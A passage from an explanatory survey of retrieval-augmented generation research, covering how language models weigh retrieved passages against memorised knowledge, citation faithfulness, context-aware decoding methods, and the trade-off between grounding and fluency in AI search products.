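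Equal weights could mean that both passages help or that the model needs neither. To find out, Lewis and colleagues gave BART the opening words "The Sun" with no passages, and it completed the title "The Sun Also Rises". So the passage seems to have determined only which book the clue would mention.

### Altering the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced every mention of a question's answer in a passage with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

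They looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which it still gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time has a ratio of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. The remaining 30% of its answers match neither and don't affect the ratio.

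Their main reader was a T5 model fine-tuned on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. Its ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also appeared in the training set, and only 1.5% on questions whose answers did not. Much of the memory that competed with the passage apparently came from fine-tuning. The ratio also grew with model size. On questions with familiar answers, it rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

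Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training set, so that memorised answers were sometimes wrong. This cut the ratio on the training questions to 2.6%. Exact match rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions.

A reader model with many passages also has to weigh them against each other. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports how altering a growing share of the passages affected the answers.

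| Passages altered | Original answer | Substitute answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.4 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| 75% | 21.9 | 48.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 68.1 |

The generated answers roughly follow the majority of the passages. The zero in the last row is not surprising, because the correct answers to these questions did not appear in the training set, and Longpre and colleagues had also found little reliance on memory for such questions. Memory may matter more when passages disagree about something the model already knows. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* reports that language models readily accept coherent evidence against their own answer but tend to keep that answer if some of the evidence supports it.

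### Newer models and the choice between sources

In these tests the altered passage counted as the right source. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) instead tested whether models could choose the better source. Wu, Wu and Zou collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and changed the answers in the source documents by small or large amounts. The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer.

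| Model | Document wrong, model's own answer right | Document right, model's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

Every model followed right documents more often than wrong ones, but the gap was 59 points for Claude Opus and only 22 for GPT-3.5. The models were more likely to follow a document when they had given their own answer a low probability, and less likely when the document's answer was far from their own. For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, and GPT-4o accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. Models are therefore most likely to repeat plausible errors, which users are also less likely to notice.

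Newer models usually follow even a single sentence that contradicts their own knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. One named John Farrow, who died long before the series was made, as the director of *Breaking Bad*. In a second condition, the model answered the question first and then saw the sentence. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

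| Model | Sentence before the question | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

GPT-5.5 correctly answered 62% of the questions without a sentence to read, so when given one it must have set aside nearly all the answers it knew. This need not be a failure, because a sentence followed by a question looks like a request to answer from the sentence. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reversed the behaviour in the three commercial models but had much less effect on the two open-weight models.

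Instructions don't always work this well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions on facts it held consistently and told it to ignore the accompanying passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with those facts, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted them, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. When the instruction was to use only the passage, accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. These passages were longer than the single false sentence given to GPT-5.5 and often came from real sources, which may be why GPT-5.2 had more trouble ignoring them.

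Models also resist passages more on some facts than on others. After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the passage's false answer for 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of questions about famous ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist most on facts that change over time or that sources dispute, and that this predicts resistance better than fame does. If this holds for current systems, it is a problem for retrieval, since changing facts are a main reason to use it. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect from how often editors had revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, but PopQA mostly covers stable facts, such as who directed a film.

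### When the passage is wrong

In May 2024, a search engine's AI answers recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer was faithful in the sense that a retrieved page, a joke in a forum thread, supported it.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) uses this case to argue that no fixed rule for choosing between the passage and memory can work everywhere. Its benchmark, GRACE, pairs the same question with different sets of facts from a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), some right and some wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer scores zero. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, methods that followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when the key fact was wrong.

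If a share $\pi$ of the contexts is right, the overall score of a fixed method is

$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S(1)+(1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

A method that scores 68 with right contexts and −65 with wrong ones has an overall score of 61 if 95% of the contexts are right, 1.5 if half are right, and −25 if 30% are right. With no context, the same model scored about −1, since it was right 43.4% of the time and wrong 44.6% of the time. Following the context is therefore better than ignoring it if more than about 48% of contexts are right. A carefully edited collection should easily exceed that share, so following every passage may work well for a company handbook but badly for a set of forum posts.

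### Citations without reliance

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations show where an answer came from. They used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, and gave it five retrieved passages for each of 1,444 Natural Questions items. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.

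The researchers then appended the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to a passage that did not support the answer, in this example an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. They gave the model the question again with the altered passage among the others and checked whether it now cited that passage for the same words. They dropped the 30% to 37% of cases in which the words did not reappear in the new answer.

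| Passage to which they added the words | Cases kept | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 936 | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the model had not cited | 476 | 57% |
| Passage that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 55% |

As a check, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited an altered passage and gave it only that passage. It reproduced the original words 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when given the passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages were therefore probably not enough to produce the answer, although the gap is smaller than the researchers expected.

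Wallat and colleagues' summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes further than their experiment supports. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were wrong. In the Apollo Creed example, the model added a citation to the Nixon article but kept citing passages 1 and 2, so it may well have relied on those two. The experiment does show that adding a few matching words to a passage can lead the model to cite it. They tested only one model and call for larger tests. They also suggest that models should be able to cite "model memory" as a source.

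### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see what triggers a citation. They ran each question twice. One run included a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included an unrelated fact with the same sentence structure. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

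They then used activation patching, which copies the numbers computed at one point in the network from one run into the other. If copying from the first run into the second makes the model cite, that point carries information that matters for citing. To measure this, they compared the model's scores for two possible next tokens, an opening bracket (which starts a citation) and a full stop. If the difference between the scores is $D$, the effect of a patch is

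$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}}-D_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the tendency to cite.

In the early layers, the model marks "Uganda" in the document and passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the model's internal state at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the citation. Disrupting one of them could remove more than 60% of the citation effect, but restoring any one of them recovered only 10% to 30%. The final layers use the combined signal to choose between the bracket and the full stop.

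The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. If the citation reflected reliance on the document, it should depend heavily on how the model produced the answer. Van Dort and Heuss therefore conclude that the model cites using a shortcut, matching names in the question to names in the document. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so answering and citing may share more than the experiment could detect.

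A shortcut of this kind would also fit the results from Command-R+. The article on Nixon contains nothing about *Rocky* apart from the planted name, while a relevant passage probably mentions the film or the character. A model that matched names from the question would therefore cite few random passages and many relevant ones, as in the table above. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models.

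Making the citation components 20% stronger repaired more than 90% of missing citations on PopQA. Weakening a set of these components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, where the model had to cite exactly the right set of documents, strengthening the components raised the success rate only from 0.1% to 2.4%. Interventions on a few components can also be fragile. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier findings that components that favour the passage and components that favour memory can switch roles when the conflict between passage and memory changes slightly.

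### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) pushes a model towards its passages without any training. The system computes the next-token probabilities twice, with and without the passages, and favours the tokens that the passages made more likely:

$$p_{\text{CAD}}(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x,c)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x,c)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the question and the answer so far, $c$ is the retrieved text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When $\alpha$ is zero, the model answers as usual.

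Suppose a town has a new mayor, and a retrieved passage names her. From memory, the model gives the old mayor a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.1. The passage changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, so the model still names the old mayor. With $\alpha$ at 1, CAD calculates

$$\text{old: }0.6\times\frac{0.6}{0.9}=0.4\qquad\text{new: }0.4\times\frac{0.4}{0.1}=1.6$$

Dividing each by their sum gives 0.2 for the old mayor and 0.8 for the new one, so the model now gives the right answer. But the formula doesn't account for which source is right. If a false passage naming Bonn as Germany's capital shifted the probabilities in the same way, CAD would change the answer from "Berlin" to "Bonn".

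AdaCAD, a later version, sets $\alpha$ for each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which measures how much they differ. The push therefore grows as the passage and memory disagree more. In the example the divergence is about 0.09, so the push is weak and the old mayor stays ahead by 0.56 to 0.44. Swapping the two sets would not change the divergence, so it doesn't depend on which side is right.

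Pham and Tran tested both methods on GRACE with Llama-3.1-8B. When the context was right, AdaCAD scored 66.8, the highest of any method, compared with 55.7 for a plain reader. They also looked at 267 cases where the context was wrong but the model could answer correctly without it. The plain reader answered wrongly in 19.9% of these cases, CAD in 47.9% and AdaCAD in 69.7%. All three were right in 11% to 13%, so the extra errors came from cases where the plain reader had declined to answer. AdaCAD's average weight with wrong contexts was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

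Their own method has the model write short notes about the question from memory, six times. A note that appears in all six runs is probably more reliable than one that appears once, and a small trained network uses this count and other signals to estimate the probability that each note is true. A final step combines these estimates with $\pi$, the share of contexts the user expects to be right. It gives an answer only if the answer's probability is above one half, since a less likely answer would lower the expected score.

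On questions the Qwen model could answer from memory, a plain reader given wrong contexts was right 8.2% of the time, even when allowed to use its own knowledge. Adding the notes raised this to 67.0%. Across GRACE, the full method scored 45.3, against 29.4 for the best alternative, but it brought no gain on questions the model couldn't answer from memory. The main practical difficulty is setting $\pi$. In their comparison across mixtures of right and wrong contexts, Pham and Tran used the true value, which the operator of a real system would have to estimate.

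### Writing two answers and merging them

*Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuarantRAG, a system that takes the structure of an answer from the model's memory and the facts from the retrieved documents.

If a small classifier predicts that a question needs retrieval, the model first writes an answer from memory alone. A second copy of the model then writes an answer based on the retrieved documents. Direct preference optimisation trains this copy to make text from the retrieved documents more probable relative to the model's own answer from memory.

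A helper model divides the document-based answer into segments, each containing one fact. The original model then writes the final answer. At each token, the system finds the segment $s^*$ that best matches the sentence in progress and adds its vector to the model's internal state:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\gamma\,h(s^*)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the addition. The model multiplies this state by a matrix $W$ to compute its token scores, so the new scores are $Wh_t+\gamma Wh(s^*)$, the model's own scores plus a bonus for tokens that the evidence supports.

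One of the paper's test questions is how the 2023 earthquakes affected Turkey's growth. The retrieved document reports a fall from a projected 5.2% to 2.8%. Suppose the model scores "5.2" at 2 and "2.8" at 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the document adds 2 to the score for "2.8", the scores become 2 and 3, and the probabilities swap.

With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, GuarantRAG averaged 75.8 over five datasets, compared with 72.5 for the best competing method and 62.8 for a standard pipeline. The rate of unsupported claims fell from 30.4% to 13.2%, which is a large improvement but does not guarantee supported answers, despite the paper's title. On HotpotQA, exact match was 34.5% for the standard pipeline, 37.1% with only the merging step, 38.2% with only the preference training and 40.7% with both.

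The system reportedly takes 33% more time and uses 16% more tokens than a standard pipeline. The token figure seems too low for a system that writes two drafts and a final answer, and it may leave out the drafts, since answer tokens rise only from 156 to 167. The merging step also needs access to the model's internal state, so it can only be approximated with commercial models.

GuarantRAG's training always treats the document as right, even though the model's answer from memory is sometimes correct. GuarantRAG kept 90.3% of its performance in a test with up to five irrelevant documents added, but irrelevant documents are easier to handle than false ones. Judging by the evidence from GRACE, a method that favours the documents this strongly would probably do badly when they are wrong.

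### Separate and joint designs

None of these experiments compares reliance in jointly and separately trained systems. The closest evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who trained readers on passages of different quality. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more the reader relied on memory, and training on passages that always contained it nearly eliminated this reliance. Jointly trained systems tend to retrieve better passages, so their generators might rely on those passages more. But a developer could get the same effect by training a separate generator on good passages, and joint training that starts with a poor retriever can teach the generator to ignore the passages.

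Some systems that direct their own searches, such as FLARE, draft a sentence before they search. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, all five models were less likely to adopt the false answer after giving their own answer. Drafting first might therefore make a model less likely to correct its mistakes using what it finds, though it would also offer some protection against false passages.

Lawton and colleagues' pipelines would suit a direct test because they use the same models and differ only in how they were trained. A researcher could replace the answers in the passages they retrieve, as Longpre and colleagues did, and count how often each generator gives the new answer.

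## Does faithfulness to sources cost fluency?

GuarantRAG's division of labour between memory and documents only makes sense if answers written straight from documents tend to read badly.

There is a simple argument that they must. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be every answer a model could write to a question, and $\mathcal{G}$ the answers that the retrieved passages support. For any measure of quality $F$,

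$$\max_{y\in\mathcal{G}}F(y)\;\le\;\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}F(y)$$

because every supported answer is also a possible answer. Grounding, which means holding the model to its sources, removes options and never adds any. Aksitov, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, start from this idea and test whether grounded answers are less fluent.

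The inequality doesn't determine the size of the gap, which depends on what $F$ measures. If $F$ measures fluency, the gap should be small, because there are usually many smooth ways to state a supported fact. It can be larger if $F$ measures perceived utility, because when no passage answers the question, the only supported reply is to say so, and a user may prefer a confident guess. The inequality also compares the best possible answers, which real models rarely write. Passages can help a model write a better answer than it would have written alone.

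### Global and local trade-offs

Aksitov and colleagues point out that "trade-off" can mean two things. They combine fluency $f$ and attribution $a$ (their term for faithfulness) into one score, the harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2fa}{f+a}$$

A system with a fluency of 0.9 and an attribution of 0.6 has an $F_1$ of 0.72, and so does one with the scores reversed. If changing a prompt only moves a system from the first point to the second, it exchanges fluency for attribution. This is a local trade-off, which appears once the developer has settled on a model, a task and limits such as prompt length. Whether there is a global trade-off depends on how different systems compare. If a second system has a fluency of 0.95 and an attribution of 0.9, its $F_1$ is 0.92, and a developer who can afford it doesn't have to choose between the two qualities.

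The argument that faithfulness can reduce fluency by limiting what a model can write applies to a single model. The usual reply, that a better model or method improves both qualities, applies to comparisons between systems, so both can be right.

### Early ratings of RAG

In 2020, RAG's developers compared it with BART, the same generator without retrieval. Human evaluators looked at 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues, one from each system. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. They judged RAG's clue more specific in 37.4% of pairs and BART's in 16.8%.

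Retrieval also made the writing less repetitive. In BART's clues, 32.4% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 46.8% in RAG-Token's and 90.0% in the human-written ones. Asked for a clue about *The Divine Comedy*, BART divided the poem into "the Inferno, the Purgatorio & the Purgatorio", while RAG named all three parts correctly.

Raters did not judge fluency in the comparison with BART, so it is only indirect evidence on this question. It shows that grounding text in sources need not make it vague. But BART was a small model that stored few facts, and a current model has less to gain from retrieval.

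### More evidence, less conversation

Aksitov and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first controlled test of this question. They took 100 conversations from QReCC, a dataset that supplies a reference answer to the last question in each conversation and the web page the answer came from. Three versions of Google's PaLM model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, wrote the reply. The researchers varied the evidence, the instructions, how much of the conversation the model received, and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words.

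Human raters judged 400 replies, and automatic scores covered the rest. PaLM itself scored fluency by classifying whether each reply made sense in the conversation, and its labels differed from the human raters' about 4% of the time. An entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another, scored attribution. Its results matched human judgments 75% of the time when it was given the whole web page, and 87% when it compared the reply with two sentences of the page at a time.

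There was no overall trade-off between faithfulness and fluency, and larger models did better on both. Lowering the temperature helped about as much as moving up one model size, so the 62-billion-parameter model without random sampling did about as well as the 540-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 0.7.

Aksitov and colleagues found the local trade-off when they limited the space in the prompt. They first gave the largest model the full conversation and no evidence, then replaced the oldest turns one by one with sentences from the web page. Attribution rose and fluency fell, while $F_1$ stayed roughly constant. From this they infer that giving the model three passages instead of one will often raise attribution and lower fluency.

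That inference depends on prompt space being scarce. PaLM could handle prompts of about 2,000 tokens, but many current models accept far more, so a developer can usually add passages without cutting the conversation. The fluency score also measured whether a reply made sense in context. A model missing half the conversation will score badly on that even if it writes smoothly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether grounding itself makes prose worse.

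Choosing among several replies brought the $F_1$ of an 8-billion-parameter model to about the level of the 540-billion-parameter model answering once. The small model answered each question with seven different prompts. The system discarded replies that made no sense, then kept the one with the highest attribution score. But the same automatic scores were used both to pick and to grade the replies, so part of the gain comes from selecting replies that score well on the test itself.

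### Four search engines in 2023

The best-known evidence for a trade-off comes from commercial products. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, ran 1,450 queries on four AI search engines in February and March 2023. Human annotators rated each answer's fluency and utility from 1 to 5, then checked its citations against the web pages. The last column of the table gives BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of a sentence matches the passage that supports it.

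| Search engine | Fluency | Perceived utility | Citation precision | Citation coverage | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 | 28.6 |

Across the four engines, the correlation between citation precision and perceived utility is −0.96. Answers from the engine with the most accurate citations were rated least useful, and answers from the engine with the least accurate citations were rated most useful.

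This is weak evidence because it comes from only four engines. If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation this strong would still appear about 4% of the time. The correlation with fluency instead of utility is about −0.84, which would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The best and worst fluency scores also differ by only 0.19 points. Coverage shows the opposite pattern among Bing Chat, NeevaAI and Perplexity, where the engines whose citations supported more of their sentences also had more useful answers.

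Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but also made its answers irrelevant when the sources were. One query, from an Oxford college's entrance exam, asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied irrelevant statements from them. An answer like this could be useless even if every citation was correct. The failure is in retrieval, so a better search could fix it without making the model less faithful.

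Copying can hurt fluency as well. The least fluent answers were to questions whose answers lie in tables, such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. The engines found no direct answer, only related facts, which they strung together awkwardly.

### From quotation to free writing

Commercial products differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of staying close to the sources. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) held the evidence constant and varied only how far the answer could depart from it. Three of their five steps are described here by how a sentence $u$ relates to the quotations $Q$ that it cites. In a paraphrased answer, $Q\Leftrightarrow u$, so the sentence carries exactly the same information as its quotations. In an entailed answer, $Q\Rightarrow u$, so the sentence may leave things out or draw a conclusion but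 may not add a claim. An abstractive answer may also include claims with no source.

GPT-4 wrote these five kinds of answer, and Worledge and colleagues compared them with answers from two other systems. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google service then found citations for each sentence. The other was Google's Gemini, as deployed in August and September 2024.

The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary Google queries, the same kind of query with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, multi-hop questions, and medical questions. Thirty-one annotators rated fluency and utility from 1 to 3 and checked the citations, and the study timed their work. The table's last column comes from the study's counts of failed sentences.

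| System | What an answer may contain | Average words | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | A list of source passages | 236 | not counted |
| Quoted | Exact quotations and a few linking words | 57 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | The same information, reworded | 60 | 11% |
| Entailed | Less information, or conclusions from it | 33 | 15% |
| Abstractive | Additional claims without a source | 38 | 24% |
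| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | Anything | 34 | 57% |
| Gemini | Anything | 48 | 83% |

Fluency and perceived utility rose as the answers moved away from the sources. Worledge and colleagues reported that utility rose by as much as 200% between the snippets and the freest answers. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average can rise that much only by going from the lowest score to the highest, so they probably rescaled the ratings first. The largest gain among the cited answers came at the entailed step.

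One question was whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* came from the same country. The quoted answer combines four accurate quotations, which establish that Enrique Dawi was Argentine and Reg Traviss is British, but it doesn't include a yes or no. The paraphrased answer is worded differently but also omits the yes or no. The entailed answer begins with "No" and gives both directors' names and nationalities in one sentence.

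All three answers are faithful. The sources support the "No" as well as they support the quotations, although neither source contains it. The first two answers were less useful because they had to avoid drawing conclusions, which faithfulness does not require. More than half of the poorly rated quoted answers to multi-hop questions had this fault. On the third-grader questions, 72% of the poorly rated quoted answers were in an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral", and on the medical questions 80% were too long. Rewording and shortening can fix both problems without adding a claim.

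Moving from quoted to entailed answers raised the share of sentences without full support from 10% to 15%. Rewording sometimes made a claim more specific than its source. Annotators also took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and about three times as long for GPT-4's answers with citations added afterwards. To check a paraphrase, a reader has to compare its meaning with the source's rather than just find the same words there.

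Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend different steps for different jobs. Quotations work best for lawyers looking for passages in case files. Free writing suits brainstorming, where mistakes do little harm. Rewriting a medical record for a patient is harder, because the text has to change and every claim still has to be right.

### Choosing the evidence first

The two abstractive systems wrote with similar freedom and at similar length, but 24% of sentences lacked full support in the first and 57% in the second. The most likely reason is the order of the steps. In the first system, GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from the retrieved passages, then revised it into the other forms without going back to the passages, so the evidence was already chosen before any rewording began. The second system wrote the answer first, then looked for sources that might support it.

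Choosing quotations first kept citation precision between 95% and 100% for all the forms derived from the quoted answer. Citations added afterwards were much less accurate. When they failed, the source usually shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. One GPT-4 answer about the purpose of plain English cited a page on an international standards body's house style, probably because both mention being easy to understand. This error resembles the name-matching shortcut that Llama-3.1 seemed to use.

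Gemini's answers were rated about as fluent and useful as the entailed answers but had far less support, with only 15.0% of their sentences fully supported on average over the four sets of questions. However, 84% of the sentences that failed had no citation, and an uncited sentence may well be true. Google also says that the sources Gemini cites are not necessarily the ones it used.

The ratings don't reflect how often a system declines to answer. On the two sets of questions that needed a web search, the grounded systems declined 44 of 300 questions, mostly because the search had found nothing suitable. Gemini declined 13, and GPT-4 with citations added afterward declined 4. On the other two sets, which came with good sources, the grounded systems answered all 300 questions sampled, while Gemini declined 42 and GPT-4 declined 28. Whether grounding leads a system to answer more or fewer questions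 depends on its retriever.

The method is also slow. Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 write each quoted answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words, then revised it and attached the citations in further steps. They acknowledge that this doesn't meet the speed and computing limits of a commercial product.

### Quotations that cannot be wrong

A language model can misquote a source even when it uses quotation marks. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a method called CHyD that makes this nearly impossible. They had aircraft maintenance in mind, where paraphrasing an approved manual can break the rules.

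The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. From then on, it may only copy. If $S$ is what it has written since the bracket, the system finds the set $\mathcal{F}$ of tokens that would continue $S$ as an exact run of text in one of the passages. It then changes the model's score $l(v)$ for each token $v$:

$$l'(v)=\begin{cases}l(v)&\text{if }v\in\mathcal{F}\text{ or }v\text{ is the closing bracket}\\-\infty&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

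A score of minus infinity gives a token a probability of zero. Suppose a passage dates the start of the Space Race to "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "August" inside the bracket. The model can continue with "2" or close the bracket, but it can't write "1955" or "July". Once the bracket closes, it can write any token again.

Signé and colleagues tested three open-weight models on four question sets, two of them medical, one general, and one about aviation and space. In the baseline, the same models marked quotations in brackets but could change the quoted words. One baseline answer quoted "anyone in the general public" where the source has "anyone". The table shows averages over the four question sets. MAUVE is an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles the reference answers.

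| Model | Exact quotations, free | Exact quotations, constrained | MAUVE, free | MAUVE, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 84.0% | 100.0% | 0.681 | 0.678 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 0.678 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3 | 87.1% | 100.0% | 0.610 | 0.589 |

The constraint made nearly every quotation exact and hardly changed the MAUVE score, except for a rise with Mistral Nemo that came mostly from one medical dataset. The few remaining errors occurred when the model produced the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token, so the system did not detect the start of the quotation.

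Signé and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small model that can only copy a span from the passage. Its MAUVE score was between 0.065 and 0.069 on three of the four sets, while the models that write sentences often scored above 0.85 on two of those three. This gap mostly reflects the form of the answers, since a bare date scores low when compared with full sentences, even if it is exactly what the user wanted. On the fourth set, the medical multiple-choice questions, DistilBERT scored 0.184, while Llama 3.1 writing freely scored only 0.048. No human rated the fluency of any answer. Gemini 2.5 wrote the sentences around the answers in the aviation set, so a high score there partly reflects similarity to Gemini's writing.

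The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets. The model still chooses which words to quote and what to say around them, so an exact quotation can be irrelevant or misleading. The constrained system was also slower on longer passages, taking 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer on the medical set with the longest passages, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without the constraint.

### Sources that a summary replaces

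Some systems shorten the retrieved text before the generator reads it, to save time and tokens. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tested how this affects citations. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 944 questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, using passages shortened by different methods. An entailment model then judged whether the cited passages supported the statements that cited them.

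With RECOMP, which summarizes the passages, the entailment model judged 86% of citations accurate against the summary but 12% accurate against the original passages. The generator had cited the summary faithfully, but the summary was no longer reliably linked to a source. Mody calls this attribution laundering.

The 12% probably underestimates the share of claims that the sources support. RECOMP doesn't record which passage each part of its summary came from, so Mody had to search for matching sentences afterwards and found them for only 41% of the summary units. The search may have missed some support, and it did not allow for support spread over several sentences. The same entailment model found the matches and graded the citations. A second entailment model, tried on 100 of the questions, gave a similar gap of 78% to 13%, but no person checked the results.

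Selecting whole sentences keeps the link to the source. The next table shows how accuracy changed as this method kept less of the text. The last column is the share of reference answers that appear in the response.

| Share of the text kept | Citation precision against the sources | Reference answers included |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 51% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 26% | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 11% | 0.49 | 0.19 |
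| 6% | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Citations remained about as accurate as before, but the answers contained fewer and fewer of the right facts, since sentences the method discards can't contribute to the answer. This loss of correctness doesn't show whether the answers became less fluent.

### Deployed AI search in 2025 and 2026

Later measurements of commercial products have focused on whether sources support the claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced a summary. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages.

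The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with one another. One summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a flight around it without entering orbit. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The 89.0% is not directly comparable with the 51.5% average coverage in 2023, because the earlier test was stricter. Liu and colleagues required each sentence's own citations to support all of it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the summary cited, and a typical summary cited eight. But the newer test may also understate Google's score, because its checker could not read social media pages. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram supplied about 13% of the citations, so some of the claims counted as unsupported may have had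 support there.

Reports written by research agents, which search many times before writing, have more mixed results. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested products from OpenAI, Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft and Google. Citation accuracy in the research modes ranged from 40% to 80%. The systems' own listed sources failed to support 97.5% of the statements in Perplexity's research mode and 74.6% in You.com's. These figures depend on a language-model judge whose verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. The test also left out about 15% of the cited pages because the software couldn't open them, which would make some supported statements look unsupported.

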